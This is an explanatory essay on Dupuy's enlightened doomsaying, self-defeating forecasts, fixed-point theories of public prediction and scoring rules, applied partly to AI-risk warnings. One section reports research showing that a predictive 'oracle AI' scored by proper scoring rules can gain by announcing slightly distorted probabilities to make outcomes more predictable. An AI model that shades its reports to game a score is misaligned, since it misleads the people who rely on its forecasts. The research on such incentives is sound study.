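# Enlightened Doomsaying and the Self-Defeating Warning Problem in AI Risk Advocacy

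## Why a successful warning looks wrong

Enlightened doomsaying (in French, *catastrophisme éclairé*) is the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's proposal that people should think and speak of a possible catastrophe as part of the real future in order to prevent it. It responds to an old problem with warnings. If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, they also prevent the one event that would have shown everybody the warning was right, so to an observer a successful warning looks much like a false alarm.

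The difficulty is greatest for disasters that must not happen even once. Dupuy has studied it mainly in relation to nuclear war and ecological collapse. It now arises for artificial intelligence too, because some researchers and executives in the field publicly warn that AI could kill or disempower humanity, hoping that someone will act.

### Jonah and Jonas

The standard illustration is the biblical prophet Jonah. In *Jonah, Chapter 3*, as published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), God sends Jonah to Nineveh, and Jonah walks into the city for a day announcing, "Forty days more and Nineveh shall be overthrown." The warning includes no condition under which the city would be spared. The Ninevites believe him, fast and put on sackcloth. Their king extends the fast to the cattle and sheep and orders everyone to give up violence. He is only guessing that God may relent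 ("Who knows?"), but God does relent and spares the city.

The king of Nineveh ordered a fast because he took Jonah's threat seriously and also suspected that it came with an unspoken condition. If he had thought the city was certain to fall in forty days, fasting would have been pointless, and if he had not believed Jonah at all, he would have had no reason to act.

In USCCB's *Jonah, Chapter 4*, Jonah is furious that God has spared Nineveh. He tells God that he first fled toward Tarshish because he knew God was merciful and expected this outcome, and that he would now rather die. The chapter never calls him a false prophet, and the editors' note attributes his anger to "narrow vindictiveness" because he did not want God to forgive the Ninevites. A later line of midrash (rabbinic interpretation), summarised in *The Meaning of the Book of Jonah*, holds that Jonah expected the Ninevites to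 repent and feared that people would then call him a false prophet. Abarbanel, another interpreter of the book, was not persuaded. Jonathan Sacks, in *Testing Prophecy*, allows both motives, resentment at God's mercy and embarrassment at looking a fool. Whatever Jonah felt, he had publicly told a city that it would fall by a certain date, and it was still standing when that date passed.

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the modern version of the point in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a book on ethics in a technological age, in a passage Dupuy quotes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," Jonas wrote. He said it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly, and that "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

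Dupuy describes how a doomsayer can lose whether or not the catastrophe comes. If it comes, nobody thanks him for the warning, and some may accuse him of having caused it. If it doesn't, people mock him for playing Cassandra, although Cassandra's curse was that nobody listened to her, and here somebody may have listened. Dupuy names this family of paradoxes "Jonah", after both the prophet and the philosopher Hans Jonas, in a passage of *The Mark of the Sacred* that Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015) reproduces.

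Jonas's word "may" matters because somebody who warns of a disaster that was never coming is also wrong, and there is no merit in that. Jonas shows that the mockers drew their conclusion too fast, but not that the alarmists deserve credit.

### Forecasts and warnings

Distinguishing two kinds of statement resolves part of the puzzle. A **categorical forecast** is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, taking everyone's reactions into account. A **conditional warning** is a statement of what will happen if a named response is not made. "Nineveh will fall in forty days" is a categorical forecast. "Nineveh will fall in forty days unless its people reform" is a conditional warning, and it is not contradicted if the people reform and the city survives.

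Dupuy's everyday example is Bison futé, the French service that tells drivers when and where to expect heavy traffic. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* ("The paradoxes of the prophecy of doom", April 2020), Dupuy points out that the service announces the traffic that would occur if drivers kept to their planned day, hour and route. The aim is for some of them to change their plans. If enough people leave on Friday instead and the motorway is clear on Saturday, Bison futé has made no mistake, because it never claimed to predict Saturday's actual traffic. Dupuy sees no logical or metaphysical problem here and does not consider the forecast a prophecy.

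Now suppose the service announced that the motorway would be jammed on Saturday, whatever anyone did on hearing this. Drivers who believed the announcement could make it false by staying off the motorway. It would then be a **self-defeating forecast**, one whose announcement makes the forecast event less likely. A **self-fulfilling forecast** is one whose announcement makes the event more likely. For example, if the radio reports that filling stations will run dry at the weekend, enough drivers may rush to the pumps on Friday to empty them. Both effects depend on people believing the forecast.

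The wording of a forecast alone often doesn't show which kind of statement the forecaster has made. Dupuy himself has classed traffic forecasts as both kinds. In *Enlightened Doomsaying* he treats rush-hour radio reports as ordinary prevention, because they are thinly disguised attempts to keep drivers off the busiest roads. But his 2005 conference paper *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* lists the next day's freeway traffic, along with election results and inflation rates, among the futures that experts announce as if they were "written in the stars". The two treatments need not conflict, since the same bulletin can work either way. Which kind it is depends on whether the forecaster has already allowed for the people who will hear the forecast and stay at home.

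A prophet cannot use Bison futé's way out because, on Dupuy's definition, he claims to announce the only future there is going to be. Once he adds "unless", he is giving advice rather than prophesying. Dupuy therefore concludes from Jonas that an effective doomsayer must be a false prophet, since he must publicly announce a future, knowing that the announcement will prevent it.

### Dupuy, and the people who warn about AI

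Dupuy (born 1941) trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique and the École des Mines. He co-founded a research centre for cognitive science and epistemology at the École polytechnique in 1982, taught social and political philosophy there until 2006, and also holds a post at Stanford University. His book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* appeared in 2002, soon after the September 11 attacks. An English edition, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, came out only in 2023. According to *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, Childs's (2025) review of the translation, the first two parts criticise economic and risk-management approaches to catastrophe, and the third turns to metaphysics, with a chapter subtitled "Jonah vs. Jonas".

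Dupuy's most developed case is nuclear deterrence. In *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023; French original 2019), he defends the principle that once a major catastrophe appears possible, one must assume that it will occur. He insists that this is not fatalism, because people may be able to postpone the catastrophe forever. In the introduction, he also mentions other threats that led him to the subject, namely climate change and the risk that advanced technologies such as nanobiotechnology, synthetic biology and human genome editing "may escape the control of their inventors". He does not name AI, though his list of technologies ends with "and the like", which leaves room for it. Nobody seems to have published a sustained application of his framework to AI, so anyone asking what it implies for AI has to argue from his texts.

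His 2005 paper does open with two warnings that come close. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". Three years later the astronomer Martin Rees gave humankind no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the century, and listed "cyber" error and terror among the dangers.

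The people who now warn about AI include some who build it, and they do not all make the same kind of statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gave their 2025 book a very confident conditional warning as its title: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in April 2025 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI systems taking over, and called the figure just a guess. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, titled a September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which is a recommendation and contains no forecast.

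The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional claim, so if every government banned superintelligence and nobody built it, the title would not have turned out false, but nothing would show that it had been true. Hinton's figure is more ambiguous. If it already allows for the efforts people will make, including those his own warnings prompt, it is a categorical forecast. If it is the chance on the present course, a vigorous response should lower it, and a listener who later sees a lower number should not conclude that he had exaggerated.

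### Three questions in one

People who argue about failed prophecies of doom tend to confuse three questions: whether such a warning can be true, whether it can work, and how anyone can tell afterwards whether it was good. Answering one does not settle the others.

A conditional warning can be true and also prevent what it describes. Only a categorical forecast has a problem, because it has to match what happens after everyone has heard it. Its truth matters because people act on a warning when they think it is true, and a doomsayer who admits to announcing something false for the public's own good will soon lose their audience. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* seems to give truth less weight, since it takes Jonas's remark as a reminder that prediction has a practical purpose and not a theoretical one. To keep the forecast true, Dupuy devises a different account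 of time, which he calls projected time, in which the prophet could announce a fixed future, be right about it, and still help to avert the disaster.

A true warning may change nothing. Dupuy holds that the usual obstacle to action is disbelief, and that lack of knowledge is mostly an excuse. His best example is the philosopher Henri Bergson's recollection that before August 1914 a war between France and Germany had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". Dupuy also cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", according to which a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist.

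If that diagnosis is right, the conditional form has a practical weakness, because it leaves the catastrophe as one possibility among others. "If catastrophe is merely possible," Dupuy writes, "then its non-occurrence is equally possible," and people will not be motivated enough to delay it. This is poor logic, because two outcomes can both be possible while one is far more likely. Plenty of people also insure their houses against a fire that is merely possible. The argument may be better as a claim about psychology, but Dupuy supports it with anecdotes rather than measurements.

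Dupuy also thinks a doomsayer can go too far. In 2019 the French ecologist Yves Cochet wrote that the collapse of globalised society was certain around 2030, give or take a few years, and that humans could now alter the course toward it only marginally. Dupuy objects that such an announcement keeps people from acting just as surely as optimism does. The wording easiest to defend as true may therefore be too weak to move anyone, while a more frightening wording may persuade people that nothing can be done.

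Sacks discusses a simple test in the Book of Deuteronomy: if what a prophet proclaims does not come true, God did not send the message. Jonah fails this test, although in the story God did send him. Sacks finds a solution in Jeremiah, and later in the medieval philosopher Maimonides. Under their version of the test, only a failed promise of good fortune proves a prophet false, because a predicted calamity may fail to arrive if the people repent, or if God relents or defers the sentence.

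This rule protects Jonah, but Sacks accepts that it also lets anyone foretell disaster without risking his reputation. It doesn't help the public decide which alarms to act on, because no alarm can fail under it. Conditional warnings do better because they clearly fail if people do not respond and nothing happens. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their armaments, thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty". The economist Thomas Schelling recalled this in his 2005 Nobel lecture and remarked that nobody at the time seemed to find it extravagant. The powers enlarged their arsenals, and the decade ended without a nuclear war. Snow's warning was therefore wrong on its own terms, and Jonas's defence does not apply to it. If Snow had written "probable" instead, ten years without nuclear war would have counted against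 him much less.

A warning is harder to judge when people did respond to it, because one has to know what would have happened if they had not. The narrator of the Book of Jonah tells readers that God saw how the Ninevites had changed and so did not carry out the threat, but people who avert a real catastrophe have no such narrator. Dupuy observes that the catastrophe they prevented continues to seem impossible, so their efforts look useless in retrospect. This effect is now widely known as the prevention paradox.

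## Can a forecast that changes the outcome still be correct?

Social scientists have argued since the 1920s about whether a published forecast can be correct if publishing it influences the event. They were thinking of prices, bank failures and elections, but their answer applies to any categorical forecast, including a prophecy of doom.

### From Morgenstern to a theorem

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that a forecast that changes the outcome could not be correct. In his 1928 book on economic forecasting, quoted in Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), he argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." He compared the forecaster's problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station.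 But Moriarty can work this out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem got worse with more people, as in any real economy.

Two decades later, the American sociologist Robert Merton made the opposite case famous. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells the story of a sound bank in 1932 that fails after depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false but prompts behaviour that makes it true. The prophet then cites the outcome as proof that he was right all along. A doomsayer whom people heed, by contrast, may have been right even though he looks wrong. Merton mentions this case only in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal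 prophecy" and sets it aside.

Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt mainly with market prices, and Herbert Simon's paper with election polls, which may draw voters to the leading candidate (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (the underdog effect). Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both papers treat the outcome as a function of the published prediction and then look for a prediction that matches the outcome it produces.

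A warning's **response function**, g, gives the actual probability of an event, g(*a*), for each probability *a* that might be announced. A **fixed point** is an announced probability that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that g(*a*) = *a*.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. For a single probability, a graph shows why it works. The response curve plots the actual probability against the announced probability *a*, with both axes running from 0 to 1, and the two probabilities are equal along the diagonal. At *a* = 0 the curve must start on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0. At *a* = 1 it must end on or below the diagonal, because no probability is above 1. If the curve is continuous (has no jumps), it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any meeting point is a correct forecast.

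A forecaster can allow for the public's reaction in advance, so Morgenstern was wrong to think that this reaction must defeat every forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is private prediction, which means working out what will happen when nobody announces a forecast.

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. If announcing a higher probability always makes the event less likely, as with a self-defeating forecast, the curve falls while the diagonal rises, so they meet exactly once. Self-fulfilling forecasts can have several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. With the paper's response function, 10,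 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points. The newspaper could print any of the three and be right, although the bank would much prefer 10 percent.

### Accuracy and prevention pull apart

Suppose the true probability of a disaster is g(*a*) = 0.6 − 0.5*a*, where *a* is the probability the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces no danger, the true probability is 60 percent. Raising the announced probability by ten percentage points lowers the true probability by five, because people take more precautions.

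| Announced probability | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The only correct announcement is 0.4, the solution of *a* = 0.6 − 0.5*a*. A forecaster could also find it by trial and error. Announcing 0.6 produces a true probability of 0.3, announcing 0.3 produces 0.45, announcing 0.45 produces 0.375, and announcing 0.375 produces 0.4125. This is Morgenstern's endless chain of reactions and counter-reactions, but each step is half as long as the one before, so the figures converge on 0.4. The steps shrink because the true probability moves less than the announcement does. If it moved more, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, even though a correct announcement would still exist.

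Forecasting a 40 percent chance of disaster is correct because the chance is still 40 percent after the announcement. Announcing that disaster is certain cuts the chance to 10 percent, so that forecast is wrong by 90 points. A forecaster who cares only about being right should say 0.4, and one who cares only about preventing the disaster should say 1. In this model, an announcement of certain doom can be accurate only if g(1) = 1, which means it prevented nothing. Dupuy's false prophet chooses to say 1. In his own theory, Dupuy also looks for a fixed point, but he uses a different account of time.

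The false prophet's choice is less attractive than it looks in the table, because g describes how people react while they still believe the forecaster. If they learn that he announces certain disaster whatever the danger, they will stop reacting. The curve will flatten, and his next announcement may change nothing.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide when more than one forecast would be accurate. If depositors react so that a bank fails with exactly the probability the newspaper prints, a forecast of 50 percent is accurate and gives the bank an even chance of failing, while a forecast of 0 is equally accurate and saves it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that forecasts can match the outcomes they produce and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes, even where a different forecast would have led to more predictable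 ones.

### When every announcement is wrong

The theorem needs a continuous response. Suppose instead that a government evacuates a coast only if *a*, the official forecast probability of mass deaths, is at least 0.5, so that the true probability is 0.8 when *a* is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. The response curve jumps over the diagonal, so no correct forecast exists.

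Holmes and Moriarty are in a similar position, since each switches outright from one station to the other. A crowd responds more smoothly. If thousands of drivers have different thresholds for staying at home, a slightly worse traffic forecast keeps only a few more of them off the road. Grunberg and Modigliani's result therefore applies better to motorway traffic than to a single government with a fixed trigger.

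Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy with many participants, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo proposes partly random forecasts to get around the jumps. He requires the forecasts to be calibrated, meaning that the event should happen on half the occasions when a forecaster says 50 percent. In the evacuation example, the forecaster could announce slightly under 50 percent four times out of seven and exactly 50 percent the other three. The disaster has probability 0.8 after the first announcement and 0.1 after the second, which averages (4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1) / 7 = 0.5. An auditor who groups all the announcements of "about 50 percent" will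 therefore find them calibrated.

Yet each announcement is wrong by 30 or 40 points. The forecasts are calibrated only over many occasions, and Perdomo's method for finding them also relies on repeated trials, with an error that shrinks as the number of trials grows. This may suit a forecaster who publishes thousands of predictions about patients or pupils, but it is little help to somebody with one warning to give.

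### Paying forecasters to be honest

Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may have reasons to announce a different one. Statisticians try to remove such reasons with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards or penalises a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. In the best known, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

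A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect a better score by announcing something other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if they would always expect a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper for ordinary forecasts. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 40 percent, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.24. Saying 50 percent raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and saying 0 percent raises it to 0.4.

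Oesterheld and colleagues asked what happens when a forecast, unlike a forecast of rain, can change the event it predicts. They were thinking partly of "oracle AI", a proposed kind of AI system that would only make predictions and not pursue goals in the world. Developers might train such a system with a proper scoring rule, and they would want to know whether it would report honestly. In the model, the forecaster knows the response function, but the person who pays the forecaster does not.

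They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some response functions have only one fixed point, and announcing it does not give the forecaster the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about the response function, the best-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point.

The disaster example shows why. If the true probability is *p*, the expected Brier penalty is (*a* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term measures how wrong the announcement is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, but a forecaster whose announcements change *p* can. With g(*a*) = 0.6 − 0.5*a*, the honest announcement of 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing 0.425 lowers the true probability to 0.3875. The forecast is now slightly wrong, which adds about 0.0014 to the penalty, but the event is easier to predict, which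 subtracts about 0.0027. The total falls to 0.23875, the lowest possible. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the Alignment Forum post behind the paper, gives the same intuition that an oracle can improve its score both by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

In this case the scoring rule rewards a little exaggeration, and it is only luck that this also makes people a little safer. If the response function is instead 0.9 − 0.5*a*, the danger is greater whatever the forecast, and the correct forecast is 0.6. The best Brier score then comes from announcing 0.575, which raises the true probability to 0.6125. The forecaster gains by understating the danger, because a disaster that is already likely becomes easier to predict as it becomes more likely.

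Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated a limit on this dishonesty. Under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, the gap between the announced and true probabilities of a two-outcome event is at most the steepest slope of the response function times the distance between the announcement and one half. In the first example, this limit is 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0375, which is exactly the gap between 0.425 and 0.3875. For a slope of 0.5, the limit is highest when the announcement is 0 or 1, at 25 percentage points.

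When there are only two possible outcomes, a differently designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the outcome's probability responds to the forecast. But the rewards must then be very lopsided. Oesterheld and colleagues describe paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and they proved that every rule that can make the gap this small has the same defect.

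With three or more outcomes, even that is impossible. No proper scoring rule can keep the error below a certain minimum for all response functions of a given steepness, and for weak responses this minimum grows at least in proportion to the steepness. A warning can easily involve three outcomes, since a forecaster may want to distinguish between a catastrophe, a limited accident and no accident at all.

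Their simulations give some idea of how large the error typically is. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished in time. The average distance between the announced and true distributions was 0.10, where 0 is a perfectly accurate forecast. However, these are toy cases, and in the two-outcome simulations, announcing a higher probability never made the event less likely, so those simulations did not include a self-defeating warning.

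Forecasts become honest again if the forecaster stops trying to exploit the public's reaction. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster who treats the latest reaction as given, announces the best forecast for it, and repeats the process will, under suitable conditions, settle at a fixed point, as the figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.45 did above. Prediction markets, in which traders bet on an outcome, also come close to fixed points if every trader is small, since no small trader can move the price enough to influence the event. A famous scientist who warns of disaster on television can influence the event, so the result for small traders does not apply.

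### Forecasting each response separately

A conditional forecast avoids part of the problem because the forecaster no longer has to predict how people will react. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (October 2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij worked out when this succeeds. They use causal models, which use arrows to show what influences what. In the basic case, an arrow runs from the forecast to the outcome. In the conditional case, the forecast may also influence a response, such as a government policy, which influences the outcome.

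One definition of a self-defeating prophecy is any forecast that causes itself to be incorrect, which covers more than forecasts that make the event less likely. The case where no correct forecast is possible has been called the "prophet's dilemma". A forecast of Covid-19 infections can be an example. Suppose the authorities impose social distancing if, and only if, the announced probability of many infections is above one half, and that there will be few infections with distancing and many without it. Announcing a probability above one half then leads to few infections, and announcing any other probability leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong.

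The forecaster could instead publish two figures, a 100 percent chance of many infections without distancing and a 0 percent chance with it. If the authorities then choose distancing and few people fall ill, both statements are correct. Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a real example because it forecasts temperatures separately for different pollution scenarios.

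The method depends on a condition that Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance: given people's response, the probability of the outcome must not also depend on the forecast. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response the forecaster named, and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. The Covid example would break the condition if the forecast also frightened people into staying at home voluntarily. The figure for "no distancing policy" would then change with the forecast, so publishing the forecast could again make it wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which arrows the causal model contains, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist exactly when the named response blocks every path from forecast to outcome. An "unless" therefore protects a forecaster only if it covers all the important ways people may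 react.

It does not guarantee honesty either. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with a 25 percent chance, and picks whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor picks the first treatment and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first treatment a 20 percent chance, the doctor picks the second, which halves the patient's chance of recovery but lowers the expected penalty to about 0.19. No result can expose the false forecast, because the patient never received the treatment it was about, and the forecast for the other treatment was correct.

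Boeken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about the responses that may occur after the announcement, and counterfactually correct if it is also right about the responses that will not. When people heed a warning, its alarming half ("if nobody acts, disaster follows") describes a response that did not occur, so only counterfactual correctness requires that half to be true. A warner could exaggerate it, as the dishonest forecaster misrepresented the first treatment, and nobody would be able to check after people had acted.

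They prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot ensure even observational correctness for every way a forecast might influence the response. They then give two remedies that work under narrower conditions.

One is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision by making their score equal the decision-maker's benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy. In the medical example, if a success counts as 1 and the bonus is at most 0.2, an honest forecaster scores 0.65 on average, while the trick that worked before scores only about 0.41. For this to work, the forecast must satisfy forecast-invariance, the decision-maker must always take the option that looks best given the forecast, and whoever sets the bonus must know that it is smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two options. Even then, the rule strictly enforces honesty only about the option taken. A warner scored this way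 could not gain by exaggerating the danger of inaction, but would not be penalized for it if people were going to act anyway.

The other remedy removes the reward for making events predictable. It penalizes the forecaster only by the first term of the Brier penalty, (*a* − *p*)². In the disaster example, this penalty is zero at the honest forecast of 0.4 and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster no longer has an incentive to say 0.425. This remedy doesn't need forecast-invariance, though a correct forecast must exist. But nobody can observe *p*, so the person scoring the forecast has to estimate it from results. The formula that Boeken and colleagues give for the Brier score requires at least two results for each response that occurs.

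### Unknown reactions, unrepeatable events

In practice, a forecaster still has to find out the response function. Palacio-Vera objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the economy, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public forecast may exist without anyone ever discovering it. He cites K. W. Rothschild's 1964 extension of their model, in which a perfect public forecast lets a market price settle at its equilibrium, but an imperfect one keeps the price from ever getting there if people believe it at all.

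Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for hope in some cases. It distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, from "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits and a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public forecast is also possible, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. But the people in this model revise their expectations after seeing earlier forecasts fail, as drivers can every weekend. Someone warning of an unprecedented catastrophe has no earlier announcements and results from which to learn how people react.

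A catastrophe that can happen at most once also makes scores misleading. Suppose the true probability was 40 percent, one forecaster said so, another said 10 percent, and the catastrophe did not come. The Brier penalty is 0.16 for the forecaster who was right about the risk and 0.01 for the one who understated it. The first would score better over hundreds of similar events, but here there is only one. If the catastrophe would kill everybody, forecasts could be scored only when it didn't happen, so the best score would always go to whoever said there was no danger.

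## Projected time: Dupuy's answer to the prophet's dilemma

A forecaster who announces a 40 percent chance of disaster can still be right after everyone has reacted, but Dupuy's prophet has to announce a single future. Dupuy proposes a different account of time so that the prophet can do this and still try to avert the disaster.

### Knowing without believing

Dupuy begins by observing that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying*, he takes an extreme case from Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi answered with an old German adage: "Things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist."

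Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) put the point more formally in an article on climate change. They reject the assumption in epistemic logic that anyone who knows something also believes it. They cite a study of floods in India, where damage kept increasing despite timely forecasts because people were indifferent to the warnings. They also cite the Colombian volcano Ruiz, whose mudflows surprised many people despite accurate risk assessments and extensive public education. Neither case proves that people knew about the danger but didn't believe in it. Villagers may also ignore a flood warning because they have nowhere to go, or because earlier warnings were false alarms.

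Dupuy blames the disbelief on **occurring time**, his name for a view of time that nearly everybody holds without thinking about it. On this view, the past is fixed and the future branches with our choices, so no branch is real until somebody takes it. A catastrophe that people can still avoid is therefore not yet real, and Dupuy argues that an unreal future contains nothing to fear or hope for.

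The closest thing to experimental evidence for this is a study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Dupuy and Grinbaum describe. When people were offered either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, 78 percent took the sure $30, although the gamble is worth $36 on average. When both chances were cut to a quarter, 58 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of $45 to a 25 percent chance of $30. People seem to give an outcome extra weight when it is certain, and a merely possible catastrophe would not get that extra weight. But the experiment involved small prizes, and the effect depended on certainty. Dupuy insists that a doomsayer must not present the catastrophe as certain, so it is not clear that he can claim this effect for his method.

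Günther Anders, a German Jewish philosopher and a friend of Hans Jonas, imagined a way to overcome this disbelief when he retold the story of Noah, which Dupuy quotes at length. Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes and nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife was allowed to wear, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that many people have died, and that they themselves are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." The day after tomorrow, he says, the flood "will be something that has been", and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. He then goes home, takes off the sackcloth and goes to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks at the door and offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become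 false". A roofer joins them because it is raining over the mountains.

Noah gives the crowd no new evidence that the flood is coming. He only changes the tense, and speaks from a time when the flood is over and therefore as fixed as anything else in the past. Dupuy wants doomsayers to do the same. However, the carpenter helps precisely in order to make the prophecy false, so the parable leaves Noah in the same position as Jonah. (An ark doesn't stop a flood, of course. It could falsify only the part of the prophecy about the dead.)

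### A fixed future that people still cause

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, Greenpeace put up posters of heads of government, aged by ten years, apologising for having done nothing when they could have avoided a climate catastrophe. The slogan was "Act now and change the future". Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes* ("Thinking about extreme events"), remarks that probably only a few eccentric intellectuals noticed the enormous metaphysical paradox in it. The future is whatever will happen, so people can help to bring it about but cannot change it.

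In occurring time the slogan is harmless, because it means "take a different branch". If people prevent a catastrophe, it remains a branch they did not take, and it will always be true that the catastrophe could have happened. Someone who announces the catastrophe to avert it is describing that branch, so the announcement is a conditional warning.

**Projected time**, Dupuy's alternative, is a loop with no branches. What people expect of the future affects what they do now, and what they do now produces the future. Since the future is fixed, an event that never happens is impossible, rather than a possibility that went unrealised. Dupuy accepts that nobody in projected time can therefore prevent anything in the ordinary sense, because preventing something requires having been able to let it happen.

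It is difficult to see how the future could be fixed if people's actions cause it. Dupuy answers by distinguishing causal dependence from counterfactual dependence. One event depends causally on another if the other brings it about, and counterfactually if it would have been different had the other been different. *Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores, 2022), a detailed reconstruction of the theory, gives an example of counterfactual dependence without causal dependence. Shores was writing in Ankara. If Shores had been in New York at that moment, Shores could not have been in Ankara one second earlier, because nobody travels that fast. The earlier location therefore depends counterfactually on the later one, although the later one did not cause it.

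We ordinarily assume that the future depends on what we do now and that the past does not. Projected time reverses both assumptions. The future would have been the same whatever people did, just as Oedipus was going to kill his father and marry his mother however hard he and his parents tried to avoid it. The past depends counterfactually on the future, although causes still work only forwards in time. If a different future had been coming, people would have anticipated it and acted differently.

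Shores asks why a different present would not have caused a different future. An event can have a cause even if it would have happened without that cause. If two assassins are waiting for the same man and the first shoots him, the first caused his death, even though the second would otherwise have killed him. But projected time has no such backup cause to explain why the future would have been the same. It may be better to read the future's independence from the present as a rule for deliberating, under which people take the future as given when they decide what to do, as they normally take the past.

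Dupuy may also be assuming more than he needs. Philosophers who hold that the future is not yet real often say that a statement like "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is neither true nor false today, because John is free to pay or not. Dupuy calls the step from free will to an unreal future "a sheer logical fallacy". He may well be right, but one can reject that step without accepting that the future is necessary. If John pays tomorrow, it may already be true today that he will, but it doesn't follow that he has to.

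### The prophet and the planners

Dupuy and Grinbaum compare three ways of anticipating what a society will do. Forecasting treats the society like a physical system that does not respond to the forecast. The scenario method, developed in France as *prospective*, describes several possible futures and treats human decisions as coming from outside the model. Only the third, prophecy, allows for the fact that decisions depend partly on the future people have been told to expect. Dupuy and Grinbaum use the word in a secular sense, for announcing a future that people's reactions to the announcement will bring about. They call the requirement that these reactions produce the announced future the closure condition. It is the fixed point of the last section, applied to a whole course of events instead of a probability.

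In his April 2020 article, Dupuy calls such a future an "endogenous fixed point" because it comes from the relation between the prophet and the audience, not from outside. Dupuy writes that the biblical prophet is using a ruse. The prophet claims to pass on a message from God about a future that nobody can alter, but he has worked out how his listeners will react and chosen a future that their reactions will produce. The method works better if the listeners don't know they are part of it.

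This prophet is more like Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster than he seems. To find the fixed point, he has to work out how people would respond to each of several possible announcements, although he will make only one. He therefore compares possible futures in private, even though he tells the public that only one future is possible.

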